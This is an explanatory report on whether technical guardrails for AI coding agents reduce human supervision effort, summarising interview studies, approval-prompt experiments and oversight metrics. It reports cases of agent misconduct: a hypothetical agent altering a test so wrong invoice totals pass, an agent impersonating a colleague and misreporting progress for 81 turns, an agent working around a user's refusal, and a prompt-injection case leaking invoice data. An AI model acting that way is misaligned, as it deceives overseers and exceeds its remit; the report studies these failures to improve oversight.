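# Do technical guardrails reduce the human effort of supervising AI agents?

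## What supervising an agent involves and which parts guardrails touch

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. An action is a step that does something beyond producing text, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. A chatbot that only explains how to delete a folder has not taken an action. Programmers were among the first to use agents for real work. Two widely used coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

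The person who gives an agent a task remains responsible for the result. Supervision effort is the human time and attention that goes into setting limits, briefing the agent, monitoring it, approving its actions, reviewing its work and repairing what went wrong. A guardrail is a technical limit or check, outside the agent's judgment, that restricts or screens its actions. Agent developers offer guardrails partly for safety and partly so that people can watch less closely. Whether guardrails reduce people's work depends on what that work consisted of before.

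### From instruction to finished work

A coding agent is a language model with a layer of ordinary software around it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact. The software sends the model the user's instruction and some standing information, such as the current folder. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in that folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message. One instruction can set off hundreds of tool requests. The closing message may be a single sentence, because the main product is usually the code the agent has changed on the user's machine.

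Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". Tests are short programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. The agent might then run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The user can interrupt at any point but doesn't have to. They may just type one line, wait, and get back a set of changed files with a note that the tests now pass.

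Some of these actions are easy to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can reverse a bad edit in a few minutes. It has no such copy of a live website or a database on another machine, so a deleted customer database may be gone for good.

### The work of oversight

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at least weekly for professional work, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so the sample leans towards experienced people with generous budgets. The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of work.

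A priori control means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of base instructions for each project and called it the most important asset. Others left the default settings alone. Several felt they had little control over how the agent operated regardless.

In co-planning, the developer and the agent settle what the agent should do before it starts. To reduce later review and repair, developers drafted plans with the agent, cut large tasks into small ones that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial fragment of code themselves. They found it hard to know how much detail to give, since agents filled gaps badly and developers could not always tell in advance where the gaps were. Past a certain point, explaining the task can take more effort than the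 agent saves. Claude Code supports co-planning with a setting that Anthropic's *Permission modes* calls plan mode. The agent explores the project and proposes a plan, and edits normally stay blocked until the user approves it.

Real-time monitoring means watching the agent as it works and stepping in when needed. The developers rarely did it. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did mostly skimmed. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small. On production software, the developers usually delegated jobs that took the agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute. One developer also found that correcting an agent rarely got it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. A guardrail could therefore save these developers little monitoring. That may not be true for agents that run for hours, and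 the researchers call for studies of longer and more complex tasks.

Post hoc review, the checking and correcting of finished work, came up most often. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype needed only for a demonstration. Developers repeatedly complained that code takes longer to understand when somebody else has written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" on a change as small as a font size. Another recurring complaint was that the agent may alter other things when it fixes a problem, so the developer has to review everything again.

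The developers took shortcuts to cope. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes. On unfamiliar ground they tended to trust the agent. One shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to too much material, which seems fair. But a shortcut saves effort by accepting a risk, and it can become automation complacency, the habit of checking a system less than its risk of failure warrants.

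The four kinds partly reflect how the interviewers asked their questions, and the researchers describe them as a useful way of organising the answers rather than a complete list. Repair should be a fifth. Dhanorkar and colleagues count it as part of review, but *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a framework built from watching 19 developers at work. In that framework, a developer who finds a fault in review either sends the agent back with new instructions or fixes the fault by hand. The framework also separates monitoring from waiting, in which the developer does something else while the agent runs.

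Guardrails affect review and repair differently. A careful developer reviews the work whether or not anything has gone wrong, but repair begins only after a failure. That failure may be far outside the code, as when an agent made by the company Replit erased a database. A well-placed limit can prevent that sort of damage and the hours of recovery that follow, but it doesn't reduce the time spent reading the finished code.

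### The main guardrails

A sandbox enforces limits on which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. In Claude Code, the operating system applies these limits to the running command, so they hold even if the command does more than its name suggests, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains.

A permission rule is an instruction, set in advance, to allow, ask about or refuse a kind of action. The software around the model applies the rule, whereas a sentence in the user's prompt only influences what the model attempts, as Anthropic explains in its guide to permissions.

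An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses one proposed action. Before running a project's tests, for example, Claude Code can show the command and let the person answer yes, no, or yes without being asked again for commands of that kind. The last answer creates a permission rule.

An automated reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. OpenAI's version handles only requests that would otherwise have stopped for a human, and it doesn't expand the sandbox (*Auto-review*). Anthropic announced in August 2026 that most of its paid plans would have an automated reviewer on by default (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

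The interview study has no separate category for approval prompts. They fit best under monitoring because they appear during the run, although the software determines when they appear and the person has to stop other work to respond. They are unusual because they are both a guardrail and a task for the person supervising. Much of the appeal of other guardrails is that they make some of these prompts unnecessary.

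| Guardrail | Human work it should reduce | Human work it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Approvals during the run; repair of damage outside the boundary | Choosing the boundary; deciding about actions that need to cross it |
| Permission rule | Repeated approvals of the same kind of action; repair after actions that a rule could have refused | Writing the rules and keeping them up to date |
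| Approval prompt | Continuous watching; repair after harmful actions | A decision at every prompt |
| Automated reviewer | Approvals that a person would otherwise give | Adjusting its policy; dealing with actions it blocks |

Guardrails directly reduce the work of approving actions, watching the agent and repairing damage. The middle column does not include co-planning or the review of finished work, though the developers in the interview study talked most about review. A priori control appears only in the right column, as added work, because somebody has to draw the boundary and write the rules. Guardrails may also reduce work indirectly, since an agent that can run tests freely inside a sandbox may correct more of its own errors before a person sees them. The sandbox allows this, but the benefit depends on the agent and the tests.

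### What would count as a reduction

For one task, the total can be written as

*E = C + P + M + R + F*

where *C* is the task's share of the time spent setting limits, *P* is planning and briefing, *M* is monitoring together with approvals, *R* is review and *F* is repair, including repair that becomes necessary weeks later. The question is whether *E* falls when people add a guardrail, for comparable tasks, while the risk of harm and the quality of the result stay at least as good as before. Without those two conditions the answer would be trivial, since anyone can bring supervision effort close to zero by not looking.

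The term *C* depends on how often people reuse a limit. A limit that takes ten minutes to write and saves ten seconds per prompt makes up for the writing time after 60 prompts. A developer who runs the same tests all day will reach that number soon, but a one-off job may never reach it.

A fall in interruptions does not by itself show how much guardrails reduce the effort of supervision. In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a billing program. The developer spends 5 minutes briefing the agent, 2 minutes answering 12 approval prompts at ten seconds each, and 15 minutes reviewing the work, for a total of 22 minutes. If guardrails then make all 12 prompts unnecessary and nothing else changes, supervision effort falls by only 9 per cent, from 22 minutes to 20.

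Removing the prompts may also let more errors into the finished work. Suppose that one of the 12 prompts had shown the agent about to alter the test so that it would accept the wrong invoice total, instead of correcting the program, and the developer had refused with a short note saying why. Without the prompts, the edit goes through. It stays inside the project folder, leaks nothing and destroys nothing, so the sandbox doesn't block it, and an automated reviewer might well let it pass. All the tests succeed. If the developer spots the altered test during review, spends 2 minutes on a correction and then reviews everything again, the total comes to 37 minutes. If the developer takes the passing tests as proof that the program works, the total stays at 20 minutes or less. That looks like the least effort on the day, but wrong invoices go out to customers. This is a silent defect, an error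 in finished work that the available automatic checks do not reveal.

The example slightly overstates how well the prompts work. A developer who has already approved many of them may approve the bad edit too, because repetition reduces attention (approval fatigue). In that case, the guardrails save 2 minutes of work without any loss of protection.

### Preventing harm and checking that the work is right

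The altered test gets past most guardrails because they screen for harm. OpenAI designed its automated reviewer to block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, probing for passwords, weakening security in broad or lasting ways, and causing irreversible damage. A program that adds up invoices incorrectly does none of this. Anthropic's reviewer also blocks overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user asked for, whether or not the agent had technical permission to take them. That check doesn't catch an agent that stays within its task but does it badly.

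Both companies advise people to keep checking the agent's work even with these guardrails. Anthropic warns that its automated reviewer reduces prompts but does not guarantee safety, and that people should still review sensitive operations. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises users to run targeted checks on the agent's code and to read the changes as they would any other proposed change.

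Reviewing the finished code can't replace the guardrails either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that actions such as running commands or reading secrets may never show up in a code change. An agent could copy a password to an outside server and then repair the billing program perfectly, and the reviewer would see only the repair.

To answer an approval prompt attentively, a developer has to assess both what the operation would do and whether it fits the delegated task (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). A sandbox limits the damage an operation can do, but it can't judge fit because it has no information about the task. When a sandbox replaces the prompt, the developer has to judge fit at the end of the run, along with everything else the agent has changed.

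## How supervision effort is measured

Each measure of supervision effort covers only part of the work, so a guardrail can seem to save more effort than it does if it shifts work to a part that isn't measured. For example, a sandbox can remove approval prompts but leave more to judge in the final review.

### Counting interruptions

The number of approval prompts in a session is the easiest measure to collect, because the software that displays the prompts can also log them. But this count treats all prompts alike, even though a developer may approve a test run in two seconds and then spend ten minutes working out whether the next command would damage a database. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, therefore separates how often people have to intervene from how much effort each intervention takes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against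 AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people with standing rules faced 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but did not reliably spend less time on permissions overall.

The time between interruptions roughly indicates how long an agent can work alone, but it favors slow agents. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a designer can lengthen the time a robot runs unattended just by making it drive more slowly.

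Uninterrupted running time can also be misleading as a measure, because an agent may run for a long time only because nobody has noticed that it has failed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and visible failure was 67 per cent of the run. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

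Interventions per task is a broader count, since it can include the times when a person steps in without a prompt. The result depends greatly on whether steps or cases are counted. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, studied a multinational company's purchasing records, which covered 251,734 cases with about six events each. They applied a rule that calls in a person when a situation has too few precedents, when the next step is too hard to predict, or when too much money is involved. Under a strict version of the rule, 53.3 per cent of steps needed no human, but only 7.1 per cent of cases could run from start to finish without one.

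### Timing the work

Intervention time is the total time a person spends on permission decisions, including writing rules. It addresses the main weakness of counting prompts, but measuring from when a prompt appears to when the person answers also counts any break they take in between. It leaves out the minute or two the person may need afterwards to get back into their own work.

A short decision time is also ambiguous, because the prompt may have been clear or the person may not have read it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four interfaces. The researchers looked at decision time together with comprehension, workload, confidence and the decisions themselves, on both unsafe and legitimate requests. Together, these measures make it possible to tell a quick good decision from a careless one.

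Review time is harder to record. People read the changes in one window, run the program in another, and may keep thinking about both after they leave the screen, so researchers sometimes ask reviewers how long they spent. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports an audit in which one author inspected 12 pairs of small programs with machine-checked proofs. Each pair had a clean version and a version with a planted flaw. The reviewer reported spending about five minutes per pair, or an hour in total, but already knew which version was supposed to contain the flaw. Someone who had to find it would probably need longer.

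Even an exact record of someone's activity doesn't establish how much they checked. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze, heart activity, clicks and keystrokes of 36 people working with a coding agent. Their paper, *Looks Fine to Me*, distinguishes perceived oversight (how attentive people feel), behavioural oversight (what they visibly do) and effective oversight (whether they look closely when they need to, in a way that could reveal a problem). In the researchers' earlier interviews, one person described long exchanges with an agent that were mostly "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". A timer would count all of that as supervision, but it might count someone who sat still and read the code carefully as idle.

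Supervision time also needs a baseline. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes dividing the human burden of using an agent by the burden of doing the same task by hand. A ratio of 1 means the agent saves no human work, and a higher ratio means it adds work. In the earlier billing example, supervision took 22 minutes, so the ratio would be 1.1 if the developer could have fixed the test alone in 20 minutes.

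This proposal calculates burden as a weighted combination of intervention frequency, supervision time, decision difficulty and the load of being accountable. Someone therefore has to decide how many minutes of supervision count as much as one difficult decision. The paper offers its formula only as an illustration, which seems right, because different weights could change which of two guardrails appears less burdensome.

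### Self-ratings and second tasks

Time is a poor measure of how hard the work felt, so researchers commonly measure that with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance on scales from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high number is bad on all six scales.

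In the original version, the person then compares the scales in all 15 possible pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times it was picked. Many researchers skip this step and take the plain average.

The choice between a plain average and a weighted score can change the result noticeably. Suppose a developer rates a review of an agent's code at 70 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 40 for time pressure, 60 for effort, 35 for frustration and 30 for performance. The plain average is 40. If the developer picks mental demand five times, effort four times, time pressure three times, performance twice, frustration once and physical demand never, the weighted score is about 54. Physical demand lowers the plain average even though it has almost nothing to do with reading code.

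NASA-TLX measures how well someone did the work only by asking for their own opinion. A reviewer who barely looked at the code can truthfully report a low workload. Their opinion of their performance is a poor check, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that people were often highly confident while missing silent defects.

An overall score can also hide changes in opposite directions, or a change in only one part of the work. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers were given a dashboard for supervising several coding agents at once. They reported less effort keeping track of the agents, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting them.

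Another way to measure spare attention is to give the person a second task at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich imagine an operator who guides a robot to a target while counting bullfinches in the trees along the way. If the operator counts more birds with a new control screen, and the robot still arrives on time, the robot must be taking up less attention. They also describe an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot. With the more autonomous controls, people completed many more sums and drove slightly better, but the experiment had very few participants.

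The method only works if the main task doesn't suffer, because people can do more arithmetic if they ignore the robot. This is difficult to check with a coding agent, whose mistakes may not show until much later. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed someone who scrolled through YouTube while OpenAI's Codex worked in the background. That person had free time, but this doesn't show that it was safe to leave the agent alone.

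### How many machines one person can run

Robotics researchers faced a similar measurement problem more than 20 years ago, when they wanted one person to run several robots. They split the operator's time into neglect time and interaction time. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is the expected time the person then needs to bring the robot back to peak performance.

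While one robot runs alone, the person can attend to others. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots that fit into the gap, and the first robot makes one more:

*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run. In Crandall and colleagues' illustration, three interactions fit into one neglect time, so the person can manage four robots. The same arithmetic applies to software agents. If a coding agent can run unattended for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of a developer's time, fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. Each agent takes 3 minutes out of every 15, so five agents fill the developer's time.

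Raising neglect time doesn't necessarily save effort. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that can work alone for a long time if its instructions are written in formal logic. Writing those instructions could take so long that the operator has less free time than before. Writing detailed permission rules for an AI agent could also take more time than it saves.

Both quantities were hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by putting simulated robots in random places and measuring how long they made progress. The estimates were consistently longer than the time people actually left the robots alone. Users foresaw dead ends and stepped in early, and they gave the robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them with longer ones. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another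 command.

They also believe interaction time has at least four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command is a minor part. The first two parts should grow with the number of robots, so interaction time is not really constant. For a developer with five agents, remembering what each one is doing could easily take longer than typing the next instruction.

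The basic formula also assumes that a machine gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting for a person:

*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1*

Wait time includes queuing while the operator is busy with another machine and the delay before the operator notices a problem. If each coding agent in the example waits 3 minutes for attention, fan-out falls from 5 to 12/6 + 1 = 3.

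Cummings and Mitchell tested this on 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Queuing delays averaged 35 seconds. Delays from problems the operator had not noticed averaged 264 seconds and made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. In the harder session, including wait time in the calculation lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software the operator used.

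The most automated software armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Even with that software, the prediction fell by 36 per cent. Another version warned operators about busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule, but they became so absorbed in improving it that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The finding that unnoticed problems cause most of the waiting is still relevant to agents, because a sandbox or an automated reviewer can lengthen neglect time without helping anyone notice that an agent has gone wrong.

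### Finding the least review that meets a target

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), for deciding how much of an agent's work people should check. The organisation sets a reliability target and then looks for the cheapest oversight policy, or rule for when a person steps in, that meets it.

The researchers tried it on clinical audits. An agent searched a patient's records to answer a question such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or conclude that the data were missing or medically ambiguous, and it had to state its confidence as a percentage. The researchers ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases for which they already had the correct answers.

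They used 375 of the cases to choose a policy for each system. Every policy was a simple cut-off: accept an answer if the agent's confidence is high enough, and otherwise send the case to a clinician. Since the agents had already finished, the researchers could try many cut-offs on the same stored answers. They estimated the reliability of each with

*R = c × a + (1 − c) × h*

where *c* is the share of cases that the policy accepts without review, *a* is the accuracy of those accepted answers, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. The best cut-off sends the fewest cases to a clinician while keeping *R* high enough. The target was 76 per cent, but the researchers required 81 per cent at this stage, because a policy that only just passes on the cases used to choose it will often fail on new ones.

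They then froze the cut-off and applied it to the other 375 cases. A system qualified only if the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76 per cent. If it failed, the researchers could not adjust the cut-off and try again on the same cases.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without any review, but they needed quite different amounts of human work:

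| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, on the first 375 cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a clinician, of the other 375 | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability over all of those 375 cases | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower confidence bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The 76 per cent target applies to all cases together, whether or not a person reviewed them. Working backwards from the formula gives an accuracy of about 84 per cent for Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.4's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was also a better guide to its mistakes than GPT-5.4's was. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet 5's stated confidence was higher for the correct one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 50 per cent by chance.

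The result depends on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that a reviewed case would end up correct 90 per cent of the time, since no clinicians reviewed the cases for this study. The assumption also means that no policy in the study could exceed 90 per cent reliability. It may be generous, because clinicians would receive the cases the agent was least sure about, and some of those may be hard for clinicians too. Those cases may also take longer to review, so reviewing 29.6 per cent of cases could take much more than 29.6 per cent of the time needed to review every case.

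The target is also low for clinical work, since it allows almost one audit in four to be wrong. At a higher target of 85 per cent, every system needed human review for more than 90 per cent of cases, so almost none of the saving remained.

Gemini 3.1 Pro could qualify only by sending every case to a clinician, because it used just five different confidence values and so had few possible cut-offs. GLM-5.2 needed review for only 10.9 per cent of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2 per cent, but it failed because the lower confidence bound was 72.5 per cent. Without that bound, it would have appeared to need the least review of the 16 systems.

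### Putting a price on mistakes

READY treats reliability as a requirement and minimises the cost of meeting it. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya include mistakes in the cost itself. In plain terms, the expected cost of one case is

*cost = all steps × cost of an automatic step + steps sent to a person × extra cost of a human decision + wrong automatic steps × penalty per mistake*

A looser rule sends fewer steps to people, which lowers the middle part of the sum, but it usually lets more mistakes through, which raises the last part.

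Pal and Bhattacharya tested the trade-off with a simple simulated agent. It learned from the first 80 per cent of the purchasing cases and then worked through the remaining 50,347, always choosing the step that had most often come next in the past. They counted a choice as correct if it matched what the company had done. Under the strictest rule they report, people stepped in 3.02 times per case and 55.6 per cent of cases finished without a mistake. Under the loosest, the figures were 1.90 times and 45.2 per cent.

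By these figures, the looser rule saves 112 human decisions over 100 cases and spoils about 10 more cases. If, for simplicity, the penalty is applied per spoiled case, the looser rule is worthwhile only when avoiding a spoiled case is worth less than about 11 human decisions. That might be true for a misfiled order confirmation, but it probably isn't for a payment to the wrong supplier.

The simulation counts every step that goes to a person as correct, which favors human oversight. It may understate the agent's performance, because a step that differs from the company's records could still have been reasonable.

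### Reporting effort beside catch rate

A supervisor who refuses everything spends very little effort and stops every harmful action, but the agent gets no work done. Studies therefore have to report effort alongside the catch rate (the share of harmful actions or defects the supervisor stops) and the share of legitimate work the agent completes. All three measurements should come from the same people doing the same tasks.

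Task completion is usually simple to record. The catch rate is harder to measure, because in ordinary work nobody knows how many errors there were to find. Researchers therefore take correct work, plant known defects in some of it, and give all of it to reviewers who don't know which parts were changed. The catch rate is the share of planted defects that the reviewers stop.

Yan used this method for actions. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan reported the number of prompts, the total intervention time, the share of overreach that people blocked and the share of required actions that went through. Dissanayake and colleagues planted some code defects that made the automatic checks fail and others that passed them. This let them distinguish people who were checking the work from people who were only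 responding to a failed check.

The clean items matter as much as the defective ones, because the catch rate doesn't measure how often a reviewer rejects sound work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. The model the researchers chose found 46 of the 47 defects that reached it, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 clean changes. The researchers also checked the reasons for its 46 correct rejections and found that two were unrelated to the planted defect.

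A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. In the audit of verified programs, an AI reviewer found 10 of 12 flaws on its first attempt, or 83 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 55 to 95 per cent.

Another weakness of planted errors is that researchers can plant only the errors they think of. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize controlled studies of oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and that criticism at least partly applies to planted errors. Planted errors are also far more common than errors in most real work. Someone who sees overreach in 7 of 18 actions has more reason to stay alert than a developer whose agent oversteps once a month, so everyday catch rates are probably lower than the ones researchers measure.

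## Approval prompts and the decline of attention

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the person who reads it recognises a bad action and refuses it. That person has to judge what the action would do, whether the task calls for it, and what it could damage. The prompt often doesn't contain enough information to judge this, and people tend to read prompts less closely as they repeat.

### What the prompt leaves out

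Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Some show only a request to allow "this action".

A command can do much more than its wording suggests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cargo build", the usual command for compiling programs in the Rust language. If the program relies on a malicious outside package, the build can read the user's SSH key, a file that works like a password for other computers, but the approval prompt shows only the two routine words. Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. When the researchers asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it proposed a script that also checked whether the file existed and searched it afterwards. The longest command Codex wrote in their tests had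 330 characters.

The damage a command does can depend on a single character. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line treats "~" as shorthand for that directory unless it is preceded by a backslash or enclosed in quotation marks. A person reviewing the command would have had to notice that these were missing.

That case is one of 290 public reports of agents misusing files that Zhong and colleagues collected from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The researchers found that the model contributed to 168 cases, the software around it to 218, and the user's review to 105, and a case could have several causes.

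In 80 of those 105 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. So in most of the cases that count as failures of review, there was no prompt to read. Zhong and colleagues argue that people switch prompts off because they face too many that they can't judge. That seems plausible, but incident reports can't show how common it is, because people write them when something has gone wrong and few would report a prompt that worked.

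Even when a command is clear, the person approving it may not be able to tell whether the task calls for it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains the raw rows.

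The paper's experiment with four kinds of prompt produced these results:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
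| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

People with the short description approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests because they lacked the facts. Rarity and long repetition cannot explain these approvals, since half of the requests were unsafe and each person made only 12 decisions. The advantage of the last design over the full log may be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval for the difference includes zero.

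Better information also takes longer to read. Someone who answers 60 prompts a day would spend about 16 minutes on them with the short description and 39 minutes with the full log. Even with all the facts on the screen, people approved between a quarter and a third of the unsafe requests.

Zhong and colleagues tried asking people about effects instead of commands. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent's commands run but holds back all file changes until the user accepts them at the end. It interrupts the user when a command tries to reach protected files outside the project. In the "cargo build" example, the user would see a request to read the SSH key, which is much easier to judge. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. Codex, which has a sandbox, also needed 0.4.

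A program answered the prompts in that test, so the result doesn't show whether people would decide better. YoloFS also moves some of the work to the final review. In 11 further tasks, an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. It accepted the damage in the other 3, so the user would have had to catch it before accepting the changes.

Refusing a request can also be more trouble than approving it. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the person could not tell whether it still stayed within the limit they had tried to set. The paper suggests that people who keep approving may do so out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving, rather than because they trust the agent more.

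### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people catch a dangerous command during ordinary work with an agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what it presented as a coding study and had them use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one routine prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

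The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89 per cent. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it would have allowed. These figures imply that 110 commands got past both. Adding the testers' decisions to the automated reviewer's would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

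People caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's catch rate stayed the same.

The setting may have made people look worse than they would at work. The testers were not in their own projects and had little to lose if something broke. Their results also depend on their experience, since people who rarely use a command line will recognise fewer dangerous commands. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while the caption of its chart, as the programmer Simon Willison reproduced it, calls them developers. Other features of the setting probably improved their results, because people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and real overreach is often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command.

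The decline from 17 to 5 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts before seeing it may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose where to plant the command, or how many testers saw it late. A better experiment would plant several commands at random points in each session.

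Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers or the automated reviewer refused in this experiment, so it is unclear how much legitimate work they blocked.

Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Willison found it easy to believe that the reviewer does better than people who must constantly approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

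Still, people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the automated reviewer. The experiment's flaws make the exact gap uncertain, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

If people caught only 17 per cent early in a session, before they had answered many prompts, fatigue during the session can't explain most of their misses. The testers may have brought habits from earlier work, failed to understand the commands, or not cared much about a test environment. A developer who takes a break every hour might therefore do only a little better.

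### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking through by reflex. The experiment supports that suggestion, but the approval rate alone does not. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 proposed actions are bad. A careful user who reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30 has the same 97 per cent approval rate as a careless user who refuses 30 at random and stops about one of the bad ones.

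We can't tell these users apart without knowing which actions they should have refused. If only one action in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent, and one who approves only 97 per cent is probably too cautious.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read some of what the agent shows them. But people may turn down a plan because they would prefer a different approach, whereas a command to run the tests leaves little to disagree about. Some of the gap between 39 and 3 per cent would probably exist even if people read everything with equal care.

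The approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Bypassing every prompt is a much bigger step than choosing "don't ask again" for one command, which can be sensible if the command runs the same harmless tests all day.

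*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about approving seven kinds of action. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36 per cent for using the internet or connected services.

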